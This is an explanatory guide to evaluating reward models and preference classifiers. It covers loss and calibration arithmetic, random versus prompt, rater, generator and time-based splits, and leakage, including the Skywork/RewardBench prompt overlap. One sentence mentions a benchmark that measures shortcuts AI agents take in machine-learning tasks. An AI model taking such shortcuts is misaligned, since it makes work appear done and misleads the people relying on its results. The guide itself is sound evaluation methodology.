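# How to split evaluation data for reward models and preference classifiers

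## What reward models and preference classifiers are, and what a held-out score measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt with a number. Developers of AI assistants train it on people's judgments about which of two responses is better, so that preferred responses get higher scores. They then use the scores where asking people would be too slow or too expensive. A preference classifier takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which response a person would prefer. A reward model can also act as a preference classifier if someone compares its scores for two responses to the same prompt. Both are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model is trained using a reward model's scores.

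Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons picked at random from their data and kept out of training. They then use it to score responses to new prompts or from newer language models, or to predict the judgments of people who did not label the data. How well the test score predicts the model's performance in these later uses depends on how they chose the test comparisons.

### One comparison, from label to training loss

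Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One response bluntly tells the user that they will be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other first acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. Suppose a rater, the person whose judgment supplies the label, prefers the warmer response. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one comparison. Some datasets use a language model as the rater instead of a person.

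To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. They connect these numbers to the rater's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks one item over another is that item's share of their combined strength. With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, the formula depends only on the difference between the scores:

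P(warm preferred to blunt) = σ(r(warm) − r(blunt)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives the warm response 1.2 and the blunt one 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability is 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so the formula doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt.

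The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater had preferred the blunt response, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever response the rater prefers (this is the natural logarithm of 2, and it matches the probability above only by coincidence). Training lowers the average loss over the training comparisons by widening score differences that agree with the labels and narrowing or reversing those that do not. Lambert notes that developers most often go through the data only once, because further passes tend to overfit the model to peculiarities of the training comparisons that do not recur elsewhere.

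### Pairwise accuracy and calibration

The usual test metric is pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie, where both responses get the same score, as half right. With seven correct orderings, two wrong ones and one tie, accuracy is (7 + 0.5) / 10, or 0.75. A model that gave every response the same score would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

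Raters also produce ties when they find two responses equally good, and evaluators often drop these comparisons. *DualEval* (2026), which uses reward models inside a system for evaluating language models, reports accuracy only on comparisons with a decisive human winner. This makes the test cleaner and probably easier, because it removes the closest calls. When evaluators prompt a general language model to act as the judge, its verdict can depend on which response comes first. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) runs each comparison through such judges in both orders and averages the results, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 0.5.

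Accuracy does not depend on how confident the predictions are. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, among comparisons where a model gives its favoured response a probability of 0.7, raters should prefer that response about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error measures how far the model departs from this. The evaluator sorts the test comparisons into bins by the probability given to the favoured response, then finds the absolute gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of correct predictions. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin.

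Suppose 100 comparisons are split into two bins. The first has 60 comparisons with an average predicted probability of 0.65, and the model gets 36 right (60%). The second has 40 comparisons with an average of 0.90, and the model gets 30 right (75%). The gaps between average probability and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.15. Expected calibration error weights each gap by the bin's share of the comparisons, which gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. Accuracy over the whole set is 66%.

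Accuracy and calibration error can change independently. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged because the orderings stay the same, but it raises the prediction for the panicking user from 0.69 to 0.83. A classifier that assigned 0.66 confidence to every comparison and was right on 66% of them would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence scores would not help identify which predictions to trust. Calibration error also depends somewhat on how the evaluator chooses the bins.

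### What people use the scores for

In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n selection takes less compute and leaves the policy unchanged. It samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to filter training data, keeping only the better responses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) organize their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, around these applications. Evaluators also use reward models to compare language models, as in *DualEval*. The choice of reward model made a large difference there: on 195 coding comparisons, a proprietary one picked the human winner 73.9% of the time and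 a public one 57.3%.

Best-of-n requires the best of several responses to score highest, which is harder than ranking one pair correctly. *RMGAP* (2026) therefore reports both pairwise accuracy and how often the preferred response outranks all its alternatives. With three alternatives, a pairwise accuracy of 0.8 and independent errors, that would happen only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Errors on the same prompt are unlikely to be independent, so the true rate has to be measured.

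Filtering compares responses to different prompts, so pairwise accuracy within prompts can mislead. If a reward model adds ten points to every response to one prompt, the comparisons within that prompt don't change, but all of its responses move to the top of the collection. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, with and without a loss term that pulled each prompt's average score towards its average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without the term had higher pairwise accuracy on held-out prompts (0.761 against 0.753), but the 30% of responses it scored highest had a mean rating 0.118 points lower than the other model's top 30%. Pairwise accuracy within prompts would not have revealed this problem, whichever comparisons were in the test set.

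A reward model is often deployed inside another model's training, where it scores the policy's responses to prompts that the developers chose. It may never receive end users' messages. To test it realistically, developers have to consider which policy will write those responses, and that policy may not exist yet when the reward model is finished. In reinforcement learning, the responses also change during training, partly because of the reward model's scores, a process known as optimization against the reward model.

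### What a random holdout estimates

A random holdout is a test set drawn at random from the same pool of comparisons as the training set. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain that the evaluator uses the average error on the test data to estimate the expected error, which is the model's average error over an unlimited supply of new cases from the same distribution. They give three conditions for this inference: the test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. For a reward model, a random holdout estimates accuracy on new comparisons from the same pool.

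Applying that figure to future comparisons assumes that they are exchangeable with the test comparisons. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) puts it this way: "the index of the random variables is immaterial." *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats independent draws from one distribution and draws without replacement from a fixed pool as special cases. A random split is a draw without replacement, so every comparison in the pool was equally likely to land in the test set. But the split doesn't make next year's comparisons exchangeable with this year's. Exchangeable variables must all have the same distribution, and a new mix of prompts or a new policy is enough to change it.

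Even when test data comes from the same pool as the training data, what a held-out score measures depends on how the data is split. Lambert describes how OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. If a developer splits such data by individual comparison, most test comparisons involve prompts that also appear in the training data. The score then estimates accuracy on new comparisons for familiar prompts. A group split keeps all the comparisons from one prompt on the same side, so the score estimates accuracy on new prompts instead.

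A random holdout is a very good way to estimate accuracy on new comparisons from the same source. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over repeated draws. It requires nothing beyond the comparisons set aside, and its precision is easy to calculate. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for training reward models, used 2,000 held-out comparisons from the MultiPref dataset. At 75% accuracy, a test of that size has a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points either way, provided the comparisons are independent. For the 120 mathematics comparisons in *DualEval*, where the better reward model reached 87.5%, the margin is about six points.

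Random holdouts are also good for detecting overfitting. Because the training and test comparisons come from one pool, a large gap between training and holdout accuracy must come from the model's fit to the particular comparisons it saw, not from harder prompts or different raters. On a test set from another source, overfitting and the change of source would both lower the score, and the evaluator could not easily separate their effects. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) describes the common practice of tracking holdout loss during training and stopping when it starts to rise.

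A held-out score becomes less reliable as the test set is reused. If a team tries many reward models and keeps the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck, and the model's test error will understate its true error (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if k models are chosen without reference to the n test cases, the errors in all their test scores are in theory at most on the order of √(log k / n), but a simple strategy that adapts to earlier results can produce a bias as large as √(k / n). For 100 models and 2,000 comparisons, these are roughly 0.05 and 0.22. These figures are orders of magnitude for bad cases, not forecasts, but they are a reason to keep one test set unused until the end.

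### Tests that resemble use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Test data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. These terms don't specify how the data differ. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on the UltraFeedback dataset and tested them on its own test set, on versions of that set with paraphrased or translated responses, and on separate mathematics and code datasets. The reworded responses and the separate datasets both involve a shift, but a model can do well on new wording and poorly on new subject matter, or the reverse.

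In a deployment-shaped split (not an established term), the test data differ from the training data in the same ways that data in real use will. If a reward model will score a new policy's responses, the test data contain responses from language models that are absent from training. If it will be used for a year, the test comparisons come from later dates than the training comparisons. According to the review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), it is well established that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent deployment poorly, and researchers have proposed splitting by query or by date instead. The review covers evaluation in general, so it does not establish how much this matters for preference data.

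To settle that, we need to know how much the score changes when the test comparisons differ from the training ones in the way they will in use. It also matters whether the models' ranking changes, because a developer who only wants the best of several reward models might tolerate a uniform drop. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a larger reward model on labels from a smaller one. In one setting, the larger model was 0.33 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one on the source dataset's test split but 2.61 points less accurate on another helpfulness dataset. The 0.33-point gap is small enough to be noise, and this is one of many pairings in the paper.

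Either kind of score may or may not predict the quality of the responses that best-of-n selects or of the policy that training produces. Researchers disagree on how far to trust accuracy as a predictor. Liu and colleagues warn that it may not match performance in best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, but *ResponseRank* relies mainly on RewardBench 2, a public accuracy benchmark, for its out-of-distribution test, citing the benchmark's strong correlation with downstream performance.

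## Deciding which part of the data must be new in the test set

A random holdout contains new comparisons, but they come from the same raters and generators (the models that wrote the responses) as the training data, and often from the same prompts. Some but not all of these will be new when the model is in use, and a developer who wants the split to resemble deployment has to work out which.

### The parts of a comparison

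Each comparison has a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, a rater a and a label ℓ. A well-documented dataset also records which generator wrote each response, the source dataset and the date. The probability of drawing a particular comparison is a product of four terms:

P(x, y₁, y₂, a, ℓ) = P(x) × P(y₁, y₂ | x) × P(a | x, y₁, y₂) × P(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂, a)

From left to right, the terms describe which prompts come up, which responses the generators write to a prompt, which rater sees them, and which response that rater prefers. The factorization follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any preference dataset. It is useful because most changes between training and use affect only some of the terms.

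If a new policy answers the message from the user who is panicking about a presentation, only the response term changes. If a company replaces its raters with psychologists, the prompts and responses stay the same, but the labels may change because different people assign them.

| What differs in use | Terms that change | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Other topics or users | Prompts | Whole prompts, topics or prompt sources |
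| A new policy | Responses given the prompt | Whole generators |
| Other people's judgment | Choice of rater, and often the labels | Whole raters or groups of raters |
| New rating instructions | Labels given everything else | Batches with different instructions |
| A later date | Possibly all | Everything after a cut-off date |
| Another source dataset | Usually all | Whole source datasets |

A reward model's accuracy can fall even when raters' preferences stay the same. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. The model has only learned an approximation of that relation from the responses in its training data, and the approximation may be poor for a policy that writes much longer answers. The relation itself can also change. If new raters prefer blunt advice where the old ones preferred warmth, even a perfect model of the old raters will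 make mistakes.

If deployment changes the mix of groups but adds no new ones, the evaluator can reweight the test results by category instead of making a new split. For example, a customer might send the same kind of coding prompts as those in the training data, but in a higher proportion.

### From the intended use to the split

*Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark paper on tabular data, classifies each prediction task by the split that best mirrors its real application, whatever statistical dependence the rows have. *mlr3spatiotempcv* (2021), which describes software for testing models on spatial data, recommends that a split mimic the situation in which the model will operate and also fit the structure of the data. In one of its examples, a model identifies the fruit-tree crop growing in a field. An image of one field contains many grid cells, and the model will have to classify fields it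 has never seen, so the evaluator keeps all the cells of a field on the same side of the split. Comparisons that share a prompt are much like cells that share a field.

For preference data, the developer first writes down who will send the prompts, which models will write the responses, whose judgment counts as correct, over what period the reward model or classifier will run, and what its scores will be used to decide. The developer then marks each part of the comparison as familiar or new in that use. Holding out something that will be familiar makes the test too hard, which is as much an error as making it too easy.

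Next, the developer makes a group split for each part marked as new. For new prompts, the groups can be single prompts or whole topics. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) applies this kind of separation to policy training by training story-writing policies on prompts from the WritingPrompts collection, excluding those in LitBench, a separate collection of stories.

A time-based split requires a date for every comparison and a decision about how far ahead to predict. *Beyond IID* trains on all the data before a cut-off and tests on a fixed period after it, with the length of that period set by the application. It then moves the cut-off back to get more pairs of training and test sets, stopping before the training set would contain less than half of the original data. Using several cut-offs helps to distinguish a steady decline from one unusual month.

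A time split does not separate the other factors. Newer comparisons usually come with newer generators, and some raters and prompts will appear on both sides of the cut-off. Sharing raters is appropriate if the same people will go on rating, but not if the model will serve new people. Where the dates are missing, a group split may be the only option. *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* recommends such a split for drug pairs when no dated versions of the data exist, with the drugs in the test set kept out of training.

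The last step is to check that training used nothing that would be unavailable at the time of use. An old comparison may have a recent label, for instance because someone relabelled it after the cut-off. The name of the generator or rater can also get into the model's input. *Beyond IID* removes the column that identifies the group when each row in a group has its own label, so that models do not overfit to that column. The same rule applies to the validation data that developers use to choose settings. If the test set has new raters and the validation set has only familiar ones, the developer will choose settings that work best for familiar raters.

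Whether overlap between the training and test sets is a flaw depends on how the model will be used. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, count it as leakage when test cases are more similar to the training data than the cases the model will see in use. By that standard, a prompt that appears in both sets does no harm if the same prompts will come up again in use.

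### Two different uses

Suppose a developer is about to train one policy against a reward model, using the same prompts the raters saw, and wants the policy to satisfy those same raters. Only the responses will be new, so there is no reason to hold out prompts. The most relevant test comparisons are pairs of responses from the policy itself, or from the most similar model available, labelled by the same raters. An earlier version of the policy is a better stand-in than an unrelated model, but neither can show how the policy will write after thousands of training steps.

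Suppose a company sells a preference classifier to customers whose prompts, language models and users it doesn't know, and the classifier may be in service for a year or more. No single split can match all the customers. The company can hold out prompts, language models, raters and recent dates in separate tests and publish each result. A customer with new prompts but a well-known language model can then look at the result for held-out prompts. An average over the tests would assume an arbitrary mix of customers.

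When the uses are unknown, another option is to gather very varied test material. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) draws prompts from an open-domain pool, takes responses from a diverse set of language models, picks its test cases adaptively, and applies this method to ten reward models. Such a test is good for finding failures, but the cases it picks for being informative may be uncommon, so its results do not estimate the accuracy any particular customer would get.

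### What a split costs in data

Holding out two factors at once uses up data quickly. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, each with one rater, and the raters are spread evenly over the prompts. To test the model on new prompts with new raters, the developer sets aside 20% of the prompts and 20% of the raters. Only 400 comparisons (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%) have both a held-out prompt and a held-out rater. Another 6,400 (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) have neither and can be used for training.

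| | Training raters (80%) | Held-out raters (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts (80%) | 6,400, for training | 1,600, discarded |
| Held-out prompts (20%) | 1,600, discarded | 400, for testing |

The 3,200 discarded comparisons pair a training prompt with a held-out rater or a held-out prompt with a training rater, so they can't go in either the training set or the test set. A random split would have given 8,000 comparisons for training and 2,000 for testing. Joeres and colleagues' software discards data in the same way when it splits drug-protein pairs by both drug and protein. In *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) object that requiring every component to be new "severely reduces usable data" when a case has three or more components.

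The smaller test set also gives a less precise estimate of accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points with 400 independent comparisons and two with 2,000. The real margin is wider because the 400 comparisons share prompts and raters. If the dataset has 50 raters, the result depends on the tastes of the ten held-out raters. Dividing the prompts and the raters into five groups each, and holding out each of the 25 combinations in turn, would test every comparison once but require 25 training runs.

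The discarded comparisons can still serve as extra test sets. Biologists already do this with paired data. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte, who sorted pairs of proteins by whether both, one or neither had appeared in training. When the two components are of different kinds, such as a microRNA and a disease, there are four classes, and *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* tests a model on all four. Prompts and raters also give four classes. If the developer moves 400 of the 6,400 training comparisons into a random holdout, one reward model can be scored separately on familiar prompts and raters, new prompts only, new raters only, and both new. All four scores come from the same model, so the smaller training set cannot explain the differences between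 them.

These separate scores can be very different. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* compares models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule. One of them, ProSmith, had an AUROC of 0.957 when the enzymes in the test set were new and 0.792 when the small molecules were. (AUROC is the chance that a true pair scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUROC fell to 0.530 on the strictest split, where both the enzymes and the molecules were dissimilar to those in training. A developer who held out only enzymes would have seen little sign of this weakness. These results are from biochemistry, so we can't infer from them whether prompts, generators or raters matter most for a reward model.

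Generators are harder to hold out than prompts because each comparison has two generators but only one prompt. Four generators, A, B, C and D, form six pairs, and D is in three of them. If the 10,000 comparisons are split equally among the pairs, holding out D removes 5,000 of them from training. With k generators, holding out one removes 2/k of the comparisons, or a fifth for ten generators.

All 5,000 of those comparisons set a response from D against one from a familiar generator. In best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, the reward model has to rank responses that all come from the same unfamiliar policy. Holding out both C and D gives one pair, C against D, in which both responses come from new generators. That leaves about 1,667 comparisons for testing and 1,667 for training. The other 6,667 mix a new generator with a familiar one, so they belong in neither set. The test would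 still compare responses from two different models instead of two responses from the same model. If a developer has access to the policy, collecting a few hundred new comparisons of its responses is probably a better use of money than rearranging the old ones.

Comparisons between different generators also offer a shortcut. If generator D wins nearly all its comparisons, a classifier can score well by recognizing D's style. Ahmadian and colleagues studied the equivalent problem in biology, where some drugs appear almost only in positive examples. Simple baselines that used only each component's ratio of positive to negative examples performed about as well as advanced models on the usual tests. Those baselines fell close to chance on a test set balanced so that each component had about as many positives as negatives. For preference data, the equivalent would be a test set in which each generator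 wins about half its comparisons. This would keep all the generators in training, and it would suit a reward model that will only compare one policy's responses, since recognizing the generator doesn't help there.

### The dispute over random splits

Before reward models were common, researchers in natural language processing were already arguing about how to split data. For years they had compared systems on standard splits, the same fixed training and test sets for everyone. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, retrained six part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on. On the standard split of a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* articles, the Stanford tagger was significantly better than LAPOS, another tagger (97.35% of words correct against 97.22%). On twenty random splits of the same corpus, it was significantly better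 only once, and it was worse twice. They concluded that the field had overfitted to the standard split, and recommended comparing systems on many random splits.

They also noticed that scores were slightly higher on the random splits, and suggested a reason. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training document and once in the test set. A random split by sentence would spread that document's sentences across both sets. This was a side issue for them because their purpose was to compare taggers.

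In *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021) judge a split mainly by whether its score matches the score on newly sampled text that users would expect the system to handle. They argue that users care how a system does on the texts they will give it, and that the annotated corpus is only a stand-in for those texts. They compared the scores on seven tasks, using new samples such as articles from another news agency for a tagger and the last year of headlines for a news classifier.

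They then compared random splits with two deliberately biased splits. For the first, they put about the longest 10% of sentences in the test set. For the second, which they called adversarial, they looked for a test set as far as possible from the training data, using a measure of distance between distributions. Most of the scores below show how much of a simple baseline's error the system removed, but the tagging scores appear to be plain accuracies.

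| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

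The random split overestimated performance on all six tasks and on the seventh, estimating translation quality. The gap was large for swapped words, where the two figures correspond to about 90% and 73% accuracy if guessing gets 50%.

The biased splits came closer to the results on new samples, but they often overestimated performance too. The split by sentence length gave a better result than the new sample on five of the seven tasks, and the adversarial split did so on four. Biased splits were not always harder than random ones, since long sentences were easier than a random selection on the emoji and news tasks.

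Søgaard and colleagues concluded from this that selecting or reweighting the old data cannot reliably reproduce new data. They recommended collecting several test sets independently, or using multiple biased splits where that is impossible.

The evidence is strong that random splits were optimistic on these tasks. The recommendation to prefer biased splits has weaker support, because neither of the two biases had much to do with how the new samples differed. For example, there was no reason to expect newer headlines to be longer. For headlines, emojis and news, the new samples were the most recent part of the original dataset, which the researchers had set aside, so this was a time-based split. The paper therefore shows that a random or arbitrarily biased split does not predict the result of a time-based one on these three tasks. It leaves open whether a split works when it follows the change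 that will occur in use.

In this data, the age of the training text affected scores considerably. Søgaard and colleagues trained the headline generator separately on three sets of text of similar size and tested it on headlines from 2004. It scored 0.208 on a measure of word overlap with the real headline when trained on text from 1999–2003, and 0.161 when trained on text from 1994–1998. Copying the first sentence of the article scored 0.110. Part of the difference between the training periods came from spelling, because "US" had been replacing "U.S." in newer headlines.

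Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, make the opposite recommendation. They trained four kinds of model to divide words into meaningful parts (*avocados* into *avocado* and *s*) in 19 languages. For each language, they set aside a "new" sample, split the remaining words randomly or adversarially, and checked which split gave a score closer to the one on the new sample. When the new sample was chosen at random, the random split predicted the new score almost exactly. Their best model scored 0.80 on both the random split's test set and the new sample, while a model trained and tested on the adversarial split scored 0.76 on its test set and 0.79 on the new sample. When the new sample was chosen adversarially, the adversarial split was closer, with an average gap of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the random split.

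This is to be expected if a split works best when it resembles the later test. All the new samples came from the same datasets as the training words, so the experiment has no data from a new source. Liu and Dorr give more weight to the ordering of the models, which carried over slightly more often from the random split. The rates were 91.5% against 90.3% for random new samples and 78.7% against 75.8% for adversarial ones. These differences are small, and Liu and Dorr say they would not extend the conclusion to other tasks.

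### When a random split is correct

*Beyond IID* describes two analysts, Alice and Bob, who work with the same financial transaction records. Alice wants to identify past fraud so that investigators can follow it up, while Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. Bob needs a time-based split, because a random one would let his model learn from transactions later than the ones it is predicting. Alice should use a random split, because the transactions she has to classify come from the same historical pool as her training data and are exchangeable with it. A time-based split would underestimate how well her model will do.

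Some uses of reward models are like Alice's. Suppose a company has collected 50,000 pairs of responses, and raters have labelled 10,000 of them, chosen at random. A preference classifier that fills in the other 40,000 labels will meet the same prompts, generators and dates as in training, so a random holdout is both the correct test and the deployment-shaped split. A random holdout would no longer be the correct test if the company had sent the easiest pairs to the raters first. Using the same classifier to filter next month's data would be a case like Bob's.

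The paper also shows that using a random split where a group split is appropriate can change how models rank. The researchers tested six kinds of model with both splits on two datasets where the application calls for new groups. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Tau was 0.60 for one dataset and 0.49 for the other. If there were no ties, the rankings agreed on about 80% and 75% of pairs, while unrelated rankings would agree on about half.

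This warning matters to anyone who chooses between models, but it comes from two datasets that the researchers picked as examples. On one of them, musk, almost every model had zero error under the random split, so their ranking meant very little. Using random splits only for validation, while keeping a proper test set, left the overall ranking unchanged (a tau of 1.00, with three kinds of model), but the models were usually better with matched validation splits.

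### Choosing a split for its result

A developer or researcher may have a motive for choosing an easy or a hard split, such as advertising a reward model or showing that reward models are fragile. Preference data give them many options, because they can hold out any of several generators, topics, rater groups or dates, alone or in combination.

Trying many splits and reporting the worst exaggerates the loss of accuracy, even when each measurement is unbiased. Suppose a reward model's true loss is three points on each of ten splits, and each test has 400 comparisons. The standard error of each score is then about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the ten measured drops will average more than six points, about double the true loss. An adversarial split adds to the exaggeration because an algorithm has searched for a test set unlike the training data. Joeres and colleagues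 found that the better their splits separated training and test data, the further scores tended to fall below those on random splits. The size of such a drop depends on how extensively the algorithm searched, and it is a usable forecast only if the data the model meets in use will be equally unlike its training data.

Accuracy may also fall because the held-out prompts are harder or the held-out raters less consistent, not because they are new. One way to check is to move half of the held-out group's comparisons into training, remove the same number of other comparisons from training, and test the retrained model on the group's remaining half. If accuracy recovers, the model lacked training data from that group. If it stays low, the comparisons are probably difficult for any model trained on this data.

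According to *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, the choice between random and adversarial tests should depend on the purpose of the evaluation, and neither is always right. The paper also examined the checklists that ACL and NeurIPS have researchers fill in with their papers. Both cover the details of the training and test split, but neither has an item on whether the test is random or adversarial. A paper can therefore describe its split in full without justifying it. Readers can judge the choice more easily if the developer writes down the intended use and the split before seeing any scores, chooses held-out groups by a fixed rule such as "the newest generator", and reports results on the random holdout next to those on every other split tried.

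## Leakage between training and test comparisons

Leakage is information about the test comparisons that reaches the model in training and raises its test score without making it better at new cases. Leakage and distribution shift can each occur without the other. Distribution shift lowers performance because the data the model handles in use differ from its training data.

Suppose a reward model scores 78% on its holdout and 66% in use. On a holdout from the same pool without leakage, it would score 72%. Leakage then accounts for six points of the gap, and distribution shift accounts for the other six. A cleaner split would lower the test score to 72% without changing the model. Recovering the other six points would take different training data or a different model. A developer who knows only the 78% and the 66% can't tell how much of the gap comes from leakage.

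A prompt that appears in both the training and test sets counts as leakage if users will bring new prompts, but not if they will repeat old ones. Many services get both kinds, so the developer can score them separately and weight the results by their share of traffic. For example, if accuracy is 80% on repeated prompts and 70% on new ones, and repeated prompts make up 30% of traffic, the expected accuracy is 73%.

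Repeated responses are harder to justify than repeated prompts, because a policy usually generates a new answer even when a question has been asked before. A test response that appeared in the reward model's training data is therefore leakage, even if the prompt is realistic, unless the service reuses stock answers.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures the shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, distinguishes three routes for leakage. Examples from a shared source can appear in both the training and test sets, test examples can be near-duplicates of training examples, and developers can repeatedly query the same holdout. In preference data, the most obvious shared source is the prompt.

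### Several comparisons from one prompt

Suppose a rater ranks four responses to a prompt from A (best) to D (worst). The ranking gives six comparisons, and the developer assigns each of them at random, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing. A test comparison's prompt is new to the model only if the other five comparisons also land in the test set. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so 99.97% of test comparisons share their prompt with at least one training comparison.

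The responses recur as well. If A against B is in the test set, A and B each appear in two other comparisons, and each has a 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 chance that at least one of those is in the training set. For 92% of test comparisons (0.96²), the training set therefore contains at least one labeled comparison for each response.

The model can then memorize which responses won. For example, suppose a lookup table ignores the text and stores only each response's wins minus its losses in the training set. In the test, it picks the response with the higher total and gets half credit for a tie. It does no better than chance on neighbours in the ranking, such as A and B, because their records against the other two responses are the same on average. It is right about 95% of the time on A against C and on B against D, and almost always on A against D. Its accuracy over all six comparisons is 73%.

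If the developer splits by prompt, the table has no entries for the test responses and scores 50%. A reward model that goes through the data once will memorize much less than a table, so the 73% doesn't estimate how much leakage inflates real scores. But it does show that a respectable score on a test with leakage requires no understanding of the responses.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a related problem during training. Comparisons from one ranking are strongly correlated, and when the developers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. With K responses to a prompt, each response would contribute to K − 1 separate updates. They instead put all the comparisons from a prompt into one batch element and averaged the loss. The model then had to process each response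 only once, and its validation accuracy and loss improved considerably. Lambert points out that averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine ranked responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

Batching affects how the model learns but doesn't prevent leakage into the test set. To prevent it, the InstructGPT team split the data by user ID, so no user had prompts in both the training set and the validation or test sets. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and capped each user at 200 prompts. Splitting by user is stricter than splitting by prompt, since one user may send many versions of the same request. It probably also helped them notice the overfitting, because memorizing the winning responses would have raised the model's score on a holdout split by comparison.

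### Skywork's training data and RewardBench

Prompts can also overlap when the training and test sets come from different organizations. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of reward models with prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The same year, Skywork AI released a training set of about 80,000 comparisons selected from public datasets. A reward model trained on it took first place on RewardBench.

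Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that the RewardBench team then told them about a possible overlap of around 5,000 prompts. These came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose prompts and responses were both generated by the language model Llama 3.1 405B. The Magpie method gives a model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, and the model generates the message. The RewardBench team suspected that the prompts had been in Llama's training data. This is plausible but unconfirmed, since some of RewardBench's sources contain prompts derived from widely used training sets such as Alpaca.

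Skywork's researchers used the RewardBench team's script to find n-grams, here runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words, that appeared in both training prompts and RewardBench prompts. They removed the matching Magpie Ultra comparisons and released the result as version 0.2. They also checked two other popular preference datasets.

| Training set | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
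|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. The remaining matches are spread across the other source datasets.

After retraining on the cleaned data, the smaller model's average score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. The researchers had expected lower scores, because leakage should raise them. The smaller model did lose 1.1 points on ordinary chat, and the larger one lost 1.5 on difficult chat. Removing all the remaining matches as well made almost no difference.

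Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed comparisons had labels that conflicted with the preferences RewardBench tests for. This would fit how the comparisons were made, since they shared prompts with RewardBench, but Llama wrote the responses and another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled them. A model trained on them would have seen RewardBench's prompts without learning which of the benchmark's responses are preferred.

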